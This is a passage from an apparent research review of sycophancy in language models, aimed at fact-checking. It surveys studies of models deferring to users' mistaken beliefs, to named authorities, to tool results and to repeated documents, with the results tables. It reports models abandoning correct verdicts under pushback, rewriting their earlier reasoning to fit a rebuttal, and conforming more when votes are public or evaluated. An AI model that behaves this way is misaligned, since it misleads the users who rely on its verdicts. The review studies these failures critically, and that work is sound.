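The user's false belief moved the models by a similar amount in both conditions. A model that had ignored the instructions would have produced the same result, so the researchers checked for this. They asked the models who would see the answer and what determined the score. They also added a second decision between RELAY, which earned points only if the user received the response, and SAFE, which earned a fixed number either way. With 0.8 points for RELAY and 0.4 for SAFE, for example, a model should choose RELAY if the user will see the answer and SAFE otherwise. In other versions SAFE was always the better choice, so a model could not do well by picking RELAY whenever the user would see the answer. The checks confirmed that the models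 understood the conditions and used them when they mattered.

The result is evidence against the idea that the model predicts, in each conversation, whether agreeing will please someone. It is weaker evidence about whether rewarding approval in training caused the deference, because a model rewarded for agreeing may have learned to agree even when the user won't see its answer. Both prompts also said that only accuracy counted, so pleasing the user brought no advantage even when the user would see the answer. A stronger test would offer a reward for the user's approval in one condition and check whether deference rose.

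An audience did change models' answers in a study of questions with no correct answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) had six models vote on whether a group should display bananas or apples in a room. They gave each model a private preference for one fruit and told it that other members preferred the other. Four of the six models sided with the others more often when their vote was public than when it was anonymous. Five did so more often when the vote would affect how they were evaluated later. GPT-5.1 reacted strongly to the evaluation but hardly at all to a public vote.

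The watchers here were colleagues, not a user, and the models were mostly older than those in the October study, but the type of question probably matters more. A model that gives way over a bowl of fruit loses no accuracy, and may even be doing what a considerate member of a group would do. On factual questions, Seo and colleagues found that it hardly mattered whether the user wrote "I will be evaluating your response" or professed complete trust in AI. An audience may therefore affect what models say about matters of taste but not their verdicts on facts.

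### Does the habit come from training for approval?

If training for approval teaches models to defer to users, they should defer little or not at all before that training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) looked for deference in 13 versions of open models from five families, including both base models and finished chatbots.

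Counting changed answers would have been misleading, because finished models start with a larger lead for their own answers. Yao and colleagues therefore measured, in log-odds, how far the model's own answer leads the suggested one before the suggestion is made and how much the suggestion reduces that lead. The answer can switch only if the suggestion removes the whole lead. If a suggestion is worth 2 units, it can overturn a base model's lead of 1 but not a finished model's lead of 3, even though it shifts the log-odds equally in both.

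Even before any training on rated answers, every base model deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked the sources of those claims in the same order as the chatbots later built from it. For example, a claim attributed to a professor swayed the base models more than one attributed to an unreliable source. Later training made the models less easily swayed and changed the size of the effects, but kept the ranking.

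The models responded differently to objections. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", base models mostly kept their answers, but every version with later training gave up its answer more often than its base model did. If the objection also named an alternative, most of the models with later training abandoned firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, and it is hard to describe as weighing evidence.

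The approval explanation is therefore stronger when a user objects to an answer than when a user states a belief along with the question. Even then, the model may instead be treating the objection as a request for a different answer, since the later stages of training also teach it to follow instructions.

Deference in a base model also doesn't prove that the model weighs evidence. Base models learn from human writing, where people often agree with someone who says "I think it's B" and contradict experts less often than they contradict strangers. A model could learn the ranking of sources by imitating that pattern. The models in this study were also small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for the largest ones.

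### Do models that resist users also resist corrections?

If deference and useful updating are one process, a model that defers little should also make few useful updates. Shapira and colleagues tested this on a set of questions, half where the model was right by itself and the added claim was wrong, and half where the model was wrong and the claim was right.

Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the claim came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates were 27% and 98%. Since half of the claims were correct, Opus 5 must have rejected many valid corrections, so the user results alone are not enough to show that it is the better model.

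A good fact-checker would rarely follow an unsupported user and would usually follow a reliable source, but neither model did both. Opus 5 barely distinguished between them, since its odds of following the source were only about 1.4 times its odds of following the user. For Sonnet 5 the ratio was roughly 14, although a rate so close to 100% makes that figure imprecise. Sonnet 5 was far easier to sway than Opus 5, but also responded more to the quality of the source.

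Such a comparison between models could simply reflect how sure each one is of its answers, since a very sure model will resist both the user and the source. The researchers therefore also compared each model with itself, before and after they took steps to reduce sycophancy. They used two system prompts that warned only about the user's claims and, in two small open models, an adjustment to internal activity. After these steps, the models adopted the source's answers less often, as well as the user's, and the two drops were closely correlated (0.87 in the four commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones).

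Some of this may come from how the claims were presented. One system prompt told the model to treat "the user's claims as hypotheses to evaluate", and a sentence such as "a textbook gives the answer as C" can also be read as a claim by the user. A model that followed the prompt literally would be less likely to accept either the user's own answer or one the user attributed to a textbook.

### Removing a thousand weights

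Shapira and colleagues disabled parts of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to test whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model, which correlations can't show. They used these models because the method requires access to their weights.

They began with 512 examples per model in which it had given in to a user. For each weight *w*, they estimated what setting it to zero would do to the loss ℓ, a number that is larger the less probable the model finds a given response:

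predicted change in loss ≈ −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

A positive result means that without this weight, the model would be less likely to give in. The researchers made a similar estimate for ordinary questions and instructions to find the weights that mattered for other tasks, and excluded those. They then set to zero the 1,000 remaining weights that ranked highest for giving in, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen. None of the examples used for the selection included an expert, a reference work or a tool.

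On new questions with the same kinds of user statement, Llama gave in on 37.5% of answers, down from 57.4%, and Qwen on 29.4%, down from 51.3%. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size had almost no effect. The models mostly kept their other abilities, and no score on the 12 general tests fell by more than 4 points. They could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they hadn't stopped using the prompt altogether.

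But they had become less responsive to reliable sources. The table shows how far they moved toward the asserted answer, in log-odds, before and after the removal.

| Claim in the prompt | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asserts a wrong answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
| Reliable source asserts a wrong answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
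| User asserts the right answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source asserts the right answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

In Llama, the removal weakened the effect of the user's false claims by 35% and of a reliable source's corrections by 53%, so it reduced the useful behaviour more than the harmful one. The result was better in Qwen, where the effect of false claims fell by 42% and that of corrections by 25%. In both models, the size of the reduction depended only modestly on who made the claim, as one would expect if the weights respond to assertions in general.

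The researchers also repeated the selection with examples in which only reliable sources made claims. Of the 1,000 weights selected this way, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples of giving in to users reproduced 85% and 70%, while a selection based on plain factual recall shared only about 1%. The overlap is much too large to be chance but well short of what a single common mechanism would produce, so part of the mechanism may be specific to users.

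The removal did not consistently reduce flattery. A score for overly positive feedback on users' work stayed at about 49 in Llama and rose from 42 to 48 in Qwen. A tendency to please users may explain that kind of sycophancy better than it explains agreement about facts.

Models also differ in how they represent such behaviours internally. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* trained a classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, when the model was giving in to the user on a factual question, then tested it on opinions. In Google's Gemma-3-12B, the classifier scored 0.91 (chance is 0.5), almost as high as one trained on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B, it scored 0.61. A result from two small models is therefore weak evidence about how Claude or GPT works internally.

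### Does a tool result carry special authority?

The strong effect of the lookup tool matters for fact-checking because a fact-checker gets its evidence through tools. In Shapira and colleagues' test, most models moved nearly as much when the user merely reported that a tool had returned the answer as when the tool itself returned it. The mention of a lookup seemed to matter more than the channel through which the result arrived.

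In August, Bronder (2026) tested whether the channel through which Claude Opus 5 receives information affects how much authority the model gives it (*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*). Each conversation asked for the colour code of an invented item, and the model could answer AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE, or abstain. Because the items were invented, the model could only get the answer from the prompt.

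In the first experiment, the model gave a false code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, and in none of 22 when an earlier assistant message stated it. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. Because the model's instructions were to retrieve a particular record, and only the tool result was that record, the difference is not clear evidence that the model gives a claim more weight because it comes from a tool.

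Bronder then announced two records in advance, one returned by the tool and one pasted into the user's message as ordinary text, and told the model to inspect both. The model now adopted the false code from the pasted text in 60 of 60 trials and from the tool in 57 of 60. Bronder had predicted in writing before the test that the tool would have the greater effect, but it did not. Because both rates were so close to 100%, the experiment was unlikely to detect a small advantage for either.

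Adding a warning label to the tool's record didn't help. When the record carried extra fields, including one that marked it "unchecked", the model still adopted 15 of 24 false codes. It also used true codes less often, giving the right code in 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the extra fields. In a separate run where the model could check the code with a reliable second tool, it did so in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code.

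Opus 5 ignored a statement from the assistant but almost always followed the same statement once the prompt had announced it as a record to inspect. The idea that models give too much weight to *any* assertion in the prompt therefore needs correcting. The model's response seems to have depended on whether the text looked like the material the task told it to use. The experiments involved one model and one artificial task, and following the record was arguably right, since the model had no other information.

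### Sources without documents

Nearly all the "sources" in these experiments were only labels, such as "A peer-reviewed reference gives the answer as C." A model given that sentence has no reasoning to examine and no passage to check for relevance, so it can only judge how reliable peer-reviewed references usually are. Shapira and colleagues had to strip the sources down this way to keep the claim constant, and the design works well as a test of whether the user has a special status.

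A sentence that merely names an authority can influence a model more than the user's own belief does. Anyone can type such a sentence, including a user who misremembers where they read something. For example, a user might write that NASA says the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, which gives the claim NASA's authority without providing NASA's page. A fact-checker that retrieves the page can weigh an astronaut's testimony against the claim. The effect of that text on the verdict is separate from the effect of NASA's name.

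## Does contrary evidence in the prompt protect the verdict?

Experiments that put a mistaken user and contrary evidence in the same prompt have produced conflicting results on how much protection the evidence gives. If a user insists that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a NASA page explaining why it isn't should help the model stand by "refuted", and a fuller text should help more. On climate science, however, some models became easier to sway as the researchers added evidence, whereas on medical treatments a single sound document cancelled most or all of the harm that a mistaken user did.

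### Rating climate findings under pressure

The climate experiment, from March 2026, used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessments, the federal government's periodic reports on climate change. The assessors assign their findings a confidence level, and the researchers asked 19 open models of up to 32 billion parameters to name that level. The models' instructions defined the four possible answers.

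| Answer | Evidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Strong, from multiple sources | High consensus |
| High | Moderate, from several sources | Medium consensus |
| Medium | Suggestive, from few sources | Competing schools of thought |
| Low | Inconclusive, with limited sources or inconsistent findings | Disagreement |

The verdict here concerns how well supported a claim is, which is a finer judgement than "supported" or "refuted".

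The researchers tested each claim at four levels of evidence. The first level gave only the claim. The second added a description of the evidence base, the third added the main uncertainties and research gaps, and the fourth added the assessors' description of their confidence. At each level, the researchers wrote one neutral prompt and three in which a user pushed for a rating of "low". In the direct version, the user claimed to know the field and called the evidence weak. In the sceptical version, the user complained that the rating seemed too high. In the appeal to authority, the user said that multiple researchers considered the evidence base quite limited. All three ended with "Please rate it accordingly."

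### Scoring near and distant errors

Besides accuracy, the researchers used the *ranked probability score* (RPS), which penalises a model more for saying "low" than for saying "medium" when the assessors' answer is "high". With four answers ordered from low to very high, it is

RPS = (F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)²

F₁ is the probability the model gives to "low", F₂ the probability it gives to "low" or "medium", and F₃ the probability it gives to anything below "very high". Each O is 1 if the correct answer falls within the same group and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores 0. Some versions divide the total by 3, which doesn't affect comparisons.

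Suppose the correct answer is "high" and two models each give it a probability of 40%. The first model puts the other 60% on "medium", and the second puts it on "low".

First model: (0 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.36

Second model: (0.6 − 0)² + (0.6 − 0)² + (1 − 1)² = 0.72

Both models would give a wrong answer, but the second scores twice as badly because its error is two steps away from the truth.

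### When more evidence made things worse

Extra evidence generally improved both accuracy and the ranked probability score when the wording was neutral, but its effect under pressure depended on the model. The table shows accuracy when the user appealed to authority.

| Model | Claim only | Evidence base added | Research gaps added | Assessors' confidence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
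| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

Mistral gained 34 points from the description of the evidence base. Llama and Gemma became less accurate with the same description, and even less accurate when the prompt also listed the research gaps. Gemma's ranked probability score also worsened over these steps, so its errors were moving further from the assessors' answer. All three models improved sharply at the last step.

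The researchers suggest that a passage about uncertainty, when it stands alone, allows a model to reinterpret the evidence in the user's favour. This is plausible because the instructions define "low" partly by limited sources and inconsistent findings, and the user says that the evidence is limited. A list of research gaps will often mention similar limitations, so it can seem to confirm what the user said.

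A list of open questions is poor confirmation, though, because careful scientists list them even for findings they are nearly sure of. If the assessors would have listed gaps whether their confidence was high or low, the list's existence has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should hardly change the rating. The content of the gaps could matter much more, but a model would have to judge how serious they are, and the last passage in the prompt already provides that judgment.

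This explanation covers only part of the decline, because Gemma lost 10 points when the researchers added the evidence base and only another 5 when they added the list of gaps.

### Copying, obeying and always answering "high"

The recovery at the last step doesn't show that a model can resist a user by reasoning from studies and measurements. The final passage describes the assessors' confidence, which is the answer, so a model can do well at this level by copying the rating without weighing any evidence. A fact-checker would be in the same position if its search returned another fact-checker's verdict, which does happen.

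The pressure prompts include the instruction "Please rate it accordingly", so a model that answers "low" may have accepted the user's belief or may simply have given the rating the user requested. The prompts would test belief more cleanly if they ended with a request for the model's own rating.

The three kinds of pressure also differ in more than tone. A report of what multiple researchers think goes beyond the user's own belief, and Shapira and colleagues found that newer models give more weight to credible sources than to the user. In the sceptical prompt, the user objects to "that rating" before the model has given one, so the prompt doesn't reproduce the objections to real answers that Kim and Khashabi studied in *Challenging the Evaluator*.

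The user may also have been wrong about every claim. Gemma-3-1B, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen2.5-0.5B all scored 0.0% on the 770 claims under the appeal to authority when they had only the claim. The obvious explanation is that they answered "low" every time, as the user asked, and "low" was never the correct answer. If so, the experiment can't show whether any model would have followed a user who was right.

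A model that always answered "high", the assessors' most common answer, would score 53.9%. Under the appeal to authority, Llama and Gemma scored below that even when the prompt included the assessors' confidence, and Mistral scored only 5 points above it. Qwen2.5-32B did better, at 66.5%.

This constant answer probably explains why the smallest model looked so robust. Gemma-3-270M scored 54.2% on the claims alone, both with neutral wording and under the appeal to authority, which is about two more claims out of 770 than it would have got right by always answering "high". The larger Gemma models scored 0.0%, 0.0% and 26.9% under the same pressure, so a ranking by accuracy would put the smallest model first, although it probably barely processed what the user said. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of users who doubt established science, describes a similar model that didn't respond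 to the user's scepticism and showed no clear trace of it in its internal activity. That model's apparent robustness disappeared when the subject changed or the conversation became longer.

A model's confidence is no better a guide to its robustness than its accuracy is. The climate researchers measured how widely each model spread its probability over the four answers. Gemma-3-4B concentrated its probability heavily in every condition, with a variance between 0.07 and 0.09. Yet under the appeal to authority, it switched to the user's answer with high confidence and was one of the models that got every claim wrong.

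Some of the findings hold up despite these problems. The request to "rate it accordingly" was the same at every level of evidence, so it can't by itself explain why Gemma fell from 26.9% to 11.7% as it received more evidence. This suggests that in at least some small open models, relevant evidence that stops short of a conclusion does not reliably protect the verdict. The overall size of the losses is harder to interpret because it combines deference to the user's belief with obedience to the request.

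### One document against a mistaken user

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested the situation that fact-checkers meet most often, in which a user states a belief in one sentence and a full document contradicts it. The researchers used 22 questions about Covid-19 treatments and 27 about other treatments, from a collection that covers remedies such as duct tape for warts. Human assessors had already rated web documents on each question. The researchers called a document helpful if it was correct and credible, and harmful if it promoted the wrong answer.

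Each question had a neutral version, a version from a user who was right, and a version from a user who was mistaken. If the treatment didn't work, the mistaken user said that their doctor had recommended it and asked how it worked. If the treatment did work, the mistaken user said they had heard that it did but didn't believe it. Nobody told the model what to answer, but "my doctor told me" adds some authority to the claim, and "Right?" at the end of the doubting version invites agreement.

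The table shows how often the models gave the right answer on the 27 general questions.

| Model | No document, neutral | No document, user mistaken | Helpful document, neutral | Helpful document, user mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5 | 81.6% | 66.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.4% | 63.0% | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 63.0% | 51.8% | 92.6% | 84.3% |
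| Phi-4 | 66.7% | 55.5% | 96.5% | 91.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 81.6% | 59.2% | 93.9% | 89.1% |

A mistaken user lowered the six models' accuracy by an average of 15 points without a document and 4 points with one. In GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the document eliminated the loss. Even the most easily swayed model answered correctly 84% of the time when it had the document, so Amirshahi and colleagues' results don't support their claim that a mistaken user often overwhelms a helpful document.

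The document did not always make the model less responsive to the user. The mistaken user lowered GPT-4.1's score by 22 percentage points without a document and by only 5 with one, but both drops are about 1.4 in log-odds. With the document, the model started so close to 100% that the same shift in log-odds changed few answers. Bayes' rule would produce roughly this pattern if the user's word and the document were independent evidence. The log-odds comparison is rough because the drop without a document is six questions out of 27.

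The mistaken user had less effect on the Covid-19 questions, so evidence had less to correct. Without a document, the mistaken user changed accuracy by at most 9 percentage points, or two questions out of 22, and some models did slightly better than with the neutral question. Amirshahi and colleagues suspect that developers trained their models with particular care on pandemic misinformation. The models may also have been more confident in answers that had been in the news for years.

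### Protection that works for false documents too

The same experiment included harmful documents, which often led the models to wrong answers even when the user was right. In those cases, the six models answered the general questions correctly only 32% to 53% of the time. With a neutral question and a harmful document, they were right 34% to 43% of the time, so a correct user usually helped, but not by much. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy was 4 points lower with a correct user than with a neutral question.

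Documents written by a language model to argue for the wrong answer lowered accuracy far more. When given a document written from scratch for this purpose, GPT-5 was right 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 1.7% of the time, even though the user was right.

A helpful document therefore protects the verdict because models follow documents, but they follow bad ones almost as readily. This fits the earlier finding that models tend to accept a single coherent passage even when it contradicts their own memory. It also partly answers the question that the two studies of users and documents left open, since a retrieved page usually has more influence than a sentence from the user.

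Models in the climate experiment may have done worse partly because of what their evidence contained. A helpful health document agrees with the correct answer and is likely to state it. The climate passages described the state of the research and left the model to work out a rating, except for the last one, which described the assessors' confidence and brought a large improvement. Evidence may protect a verdict much better when it states a conclusion than when the model has to draw one. Differences between the models can't fully explain the gap, because both experiments included Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. But the health questions had only two possible answers, and the health prompts didn't tell the model to agree with the user, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the gap.

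### The same trials, a different question

The wording of a question can also reveal what the user expects. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of real clinical trials and asked about the treatment in a positive or a negative way. In one pair of questions, the user asked how effective or how ineffective the treatment was. In other pairs, the user reported hearing from a friend, a doctor or an online article that the treatment worked, or that it didn't. Both versions of each question came with the same abstracts, from about five trials.

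Yun and colleagues then checked whether two answers drew the same conclusion from the trials. The conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time when the same positive question was asked twice, and 72.0% of the time when one question was positive and the other negative. The wording therefore had an effect with the evidence held fixed, but it was small compared with the 24% of cases in which a model contradicted itself on an identical question. The gap was wider in four-turn conversations where the user moved from a question to a firm decision. There, the conclusions agreed 78.4% of the time when both conversations were positive and 70.7% of the time when one was positive and the other negative.

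The study measured consistency, so it can't show which of two conflicting answers was correct. It also got its baseline by repeating only the positive questions. If negative questions such as "Does X not work for Y?" are confusing enough to make answers more variable, that would explain some of the 4-point gap.

### More documents, or the same one again

A real search usually returns several documents. In the health experiment, GPT-4.1 often answered every question correctly when it was given eight helpful passages and two bad ones, and a mistaken user made little difference. With eight passages written to mislead and two helpful ones, it was right on 4% of the general questions when the user was right, and on none when the user was mistaken. The larger group always came first, so the difference could be due to the number of passages, their position, or both.

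Following the majority is sensible if the documents are independent, but web pages often copy one another. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models distinguish independent documents from copies. The study introduced GroupQA, a set of 15,058 documents and 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" For each question, Naphade searched Google for a statement of each side, kept the most relevant paragraph from each page and removed the page's address and date. No user states a belief in these prompts, so the study sets the documents against the model's own first answer.

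Naphade gave each model up to ten documents that opposed its first answer. The documents were distinct search results in one condition and paraphrases of a single document in the other. The table shows how often the answer flipped on a sample of 200 questions and the average number of documents it took when it did.

| Model | Flipped by distinct documents | Flipped by paraphrases | Distinct documents needed | Paraphrases needed |
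|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 | 2.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 | 1.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 | 1.95 |

Every model flipped more often after paraphrases of a document it had already read than after distinct documents, even though a paraphrase adds no new evidence and so, by Bayes' rule, should have no further effect. Naphade compares this to the *illusory truth effect*, in which people rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly.

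With only one or two documents, however, distinct documents changed Llama-3.1-70B's answer more often than paraphrases did. Paraphrases overtook them only as the number of documents grew, possibly because the distinct documents sometimes ran out. Questions had fewer than five distinct documents on each side on average, while a language model can produce as many paraphrases as the test needs, so the paraphrases may have had more chances to flip the answer. The model-written paraphrases may also have read more clearly than paragraphs from the open web. The experiment is good evidence that repetition sways models, but weaker evidence that it sways them more than independent support does.

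One opposing document reduced the effect. When Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more to one side, the models flipped less often and needed more documents to do so. In Llama-3.1-70B, the opposing document also weakened the effect of paraphrases more than that of distinct documents, though this didn't hold consistently in the smaller models. This suggests that when a fact-checker's user is mistaken, one good page could reduce the influence of many pages that repeat the user's myth. Amirshahi and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4.1. When the prompt contained one document written from scratch to mislead and the user was right, adding a helpful document raised accuracy from 1.7% to between 39% and 45%, so the model was still wrong more than half the time.

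Naphade also concludes that documents sway larger models less, but the evidence for this is modest. The curve fitted to ten open models predicts that documents will shift the probability of "yes" by an average of 0.18 at 1 billion parameters and 0.12 at 70 billion. The paper separately reports a shift of 0.0074 for Llama-3.1-70B, far below the curve. That number is close to the change in the model's average probability of "yes", from 0.681 to 0.688, in which shifts toward "yes" and toward "no" cancel out. In the climate experiment, robustness didn't rise steadily with size.

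Asking the model which document most affected its answer is of little use. Naphade had Llama-3.1-70B name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of the questions, compared with roughly 11% for guessing among about nine documents.

### Which document comes first

The order of the documents made only a small difference in these experiments. Naphade found that Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its first answer when the document supporting it came before the opposing one. In the health experiment, GPT-4.1 tended to do slightly better when the helpful document came second. For instance, when the opposing document was written from scratch, its accuracy was 39.1% with the helpful document first and 45.0% with it second, though this difference could be due to chance.

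The two effects point in opposite directions, and both are much smaller than the 50-point swing Xie and colleagues found in Llama2-7B. Moving a good page to the top or bottom of the prompt is therefore unlikely to improve the verdict much, at least with models like these. Replacing a bad page with a good one changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by 60 points when the user was mistaken.

### Newer models

The climate, health and GroupQA experiments all used models at least a generation behind the current ones. Tests of more recent models have included either a mistaken user or accumulating evidence, but not both.

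*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand et al., 2026) examines how models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol revise a probability as evidence arrives. In a typical task, a model estimated the chance that a particular drug reduces the activity of a particular gene in one line of cancer cells, after each of up to 16 results from related experiments. The models generally raised their estimates after supporting results and lowered them after contrary ones, but they overreacted. For example, a model overreacts if it multiplies the odds by ten after results that turn out to justify multiplying them by three. The order of the results also affected the models' answers, and Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave too much weight to broad summaries that bore only indirectly on the hypothesis.

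If a model overreacts to documents, sound documents would protect it well from a mistaken user, but unsound ones would leave it very vulnerable to the user's mistake. The health experiment showed this pattern, though with different models and much simpler evidence.

In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the patient held a mistaken belief about their own diagnosis, and no retrieved document contradicted it. The models switched to the patient's diagnosis 23.2% of the time, averaged over all models and the three kinds of belief that could be scored this way. The rate rose to 32.1% when that diagnosis closely resembled the correct one. As with the research gaps, a mistaken belief seems to do more harm when the evidence can be read as fitting it. When the patient named an invented disease, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it 2.8% of the time, and the older Gemma-3-27B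 adopted it 50% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Luna had a different weakness. When the patient's mistaken diagnosis was close to the right one, Luna adopted it in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, usually to a third diagnosis that the patient had not suggested. Some of these changes may have been chance, but they show how a user's belief might lead a model to drop a correct verdict without accepting the belief. A test that counted only agreement with the user would miss these changes.

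A good document can protect the verdict only if it reaches the prompt. GPT-5 answered 98.7% of the general health questions correctly when the prompt contained a helpful document and the user's mistaken belief. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, where chatbots had to find their own evidence on the web, GPT-5 accepted 64% of the false premises built into questions about the news, and Gemini 3 Pro accepted 20%. Having to search can't fully explain these errors, because news events are harder to check than home remedies and a false premise is easier to overlook than a stated belief. But there was also no guarantee that a page contradicting the user would be in the prompt when these chatbots answered.

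## Does it matter whether the belief comes before or after the verdict?

Many experiments put the user's belief in the first message, next to the question. In real conversations, the disagreement often starts after the verdict. Suppose a user asks whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the model retrieves NASA's page and answers "refuted". The user replies, "I think it is visible. Astronauts have photographed it."

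In this reply, the user objects after the verdict. The user could instead have written the same words in the first message, as a belief stated with the claim. A tester could also leave the user out, show the model the two conflicting answers side by side, and ask which is more accurate.

The content is the same in all three arrangements, but the rest of the prompt differs. When the belief comes with the claim, the model reads NASA's page with the user's view already in the prompt and before giving an answer. When the two answers are side by side, neither is attributed to the user or the model, and the task is to compare them. After an objection, the model's own verdict is in the prompt, and Huang and Zhang's repeat runs showed that a model tends to stick to an answer it has already given. But the objection is the last thing the model reads, and it can look like a request for a different answer.

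Under Bayes' rule, the order in which the same evidence arrives doesn't affect the conclusion. But an objection may carry slightly more information than an opening belief, because the user has seen the verdict and still disagrees. This could justify a small extra shift toward the user's view if the user had read the NASA page carefully, but none if the user would have objected to any unwelcome answer.

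### Follow-up or side by side

In 2025, Kim and Khashabi compared how models respond to objections with how they make side-by-side judgements. Eight models answered multiple-choice questions and wrote out their reasoning. The questions, 300 from each of five sets, covered common sense, logic, medicine and academic subjects. For each model, the researchers then picked questions on which another model gave a different answer. For most models, the first answer was right on half of these questions. When it was wrong, the other model's answer was always right.

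In the follow-up arrangement, the model received the rival's full reasoning in the next message and was asked to assess it and choose a final answer. In the side-by-side arrangement, the model received the question and both answers in one new prompt and was asked which answer was more accurate. The table shows how often each model adopted the rival answer.

| Model | Gave up a correct answer: follow-up | Gave up a correct answer: side by side | Corrected a wrong answer: follow-up | Corrected a wrong answer: side by side |
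|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 27.5% | 22.3% | 45.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.5% | 13.4% | 49.0% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.8% | 16.3% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.5% | 56.1% | 80.3% | 73.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.8% | 35.7% | 46.6% | 54.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.3% | 43.4% | 91.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 49.6% | 25.7% | 80.6% | 55.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66.7% | 35.5% | 89.1% | 71.3% |
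| Average | 45.2% | 31.1% | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Every model except GPT-4o mini adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when the two answers were shown side by side, and the gap was largest in the three Llama models. But the follow-up also led the models to correct more of their own mistakes, so it made them more likely to switch whether their first answer was right or wrong. If half of the first answers were right, the average switching rates would give a final accuracy of about 61% after follow-ups and 62% after side-by-side judgements.

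A fact-checker whose verdicts are usually right can lose more accuracy when challenged. If 90% of the first answers were right, someone challenged all of them, and the rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall to 56% after follow-ups and to 68% after side-by-side judgements.

Kim and Khashabi wanted a neutral tone, so their follow-up message began "Please assess the following reasoning", avoided phrases such as "I think", and did not state anyone's belief. The comparison therefore shows what happens when an argument arrives in a later turn, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of a user's opinion.

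### Reasons and tone

Kim and Khashabi also varied the content and tone of the follow-up. These are averages over the eight models.

| Follow-up message | Gave up a correct answer | Corrected a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning, formal | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| Half of the reasoning, formal | 34.3% | 51.9% |
| Answer only, formal | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| One short point of disagreement, casual | 38.1% | 58.8% |
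| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |

Among the formal messages, those with more reasoning were more persuasive, even when their conclusion was wrong. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded both arguments on a 25-point scale in 319 of the disagreements. On average, the rival argument scored 0.9 points higher than the original when the model switched and 2.6 points lower when it didn't.

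The most persuasive message gave no reasons. Kim and Khashabi attribute its success to a casual and assertive tone. Casualness can't be the whole explanation, because "Are you sure? I think the answer is C" is just as casual and overturned far fewer correct answers. The formal answer-only message also included an instruction to take the model's prior analysis into account, which the casual messages did not. A model could also take "should be" as a correction from someone who has the answer key. Some of the difference between 16% and 76% may therefore come from the different instructions the messages seemed to give.

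When the models switched answers, their replies seldom included an apology. Kim and Khashabi report that the models instead distorted or discarded their original reasoning to match the rebuttal. In a fact-checker, this could produce a wrong verdict with a justification that seems to support it.

### Belief first or answer first

Kim and Khashabi did not test a belief stated with the claim, but the SycEval benchmark compared objections stated with the question to objections raised after the model answered. On mathematics problems, models gave in 61.75% of the time when the objection came with the question and 56.52% when it came after their answer. On medical questions, the order made no significant difference.

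In Gupta and colleagues' corrected comparison, the direction of the order effect depended on the model. When the objection came first on multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B followed the user 33 points less often, while Qwen3-4B did so 20 points more often. Expressing doubt may have less effect than naming an alternative. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) found that pushback with no content changed fewer answers than a stated wrong opinion in two of three small open models.

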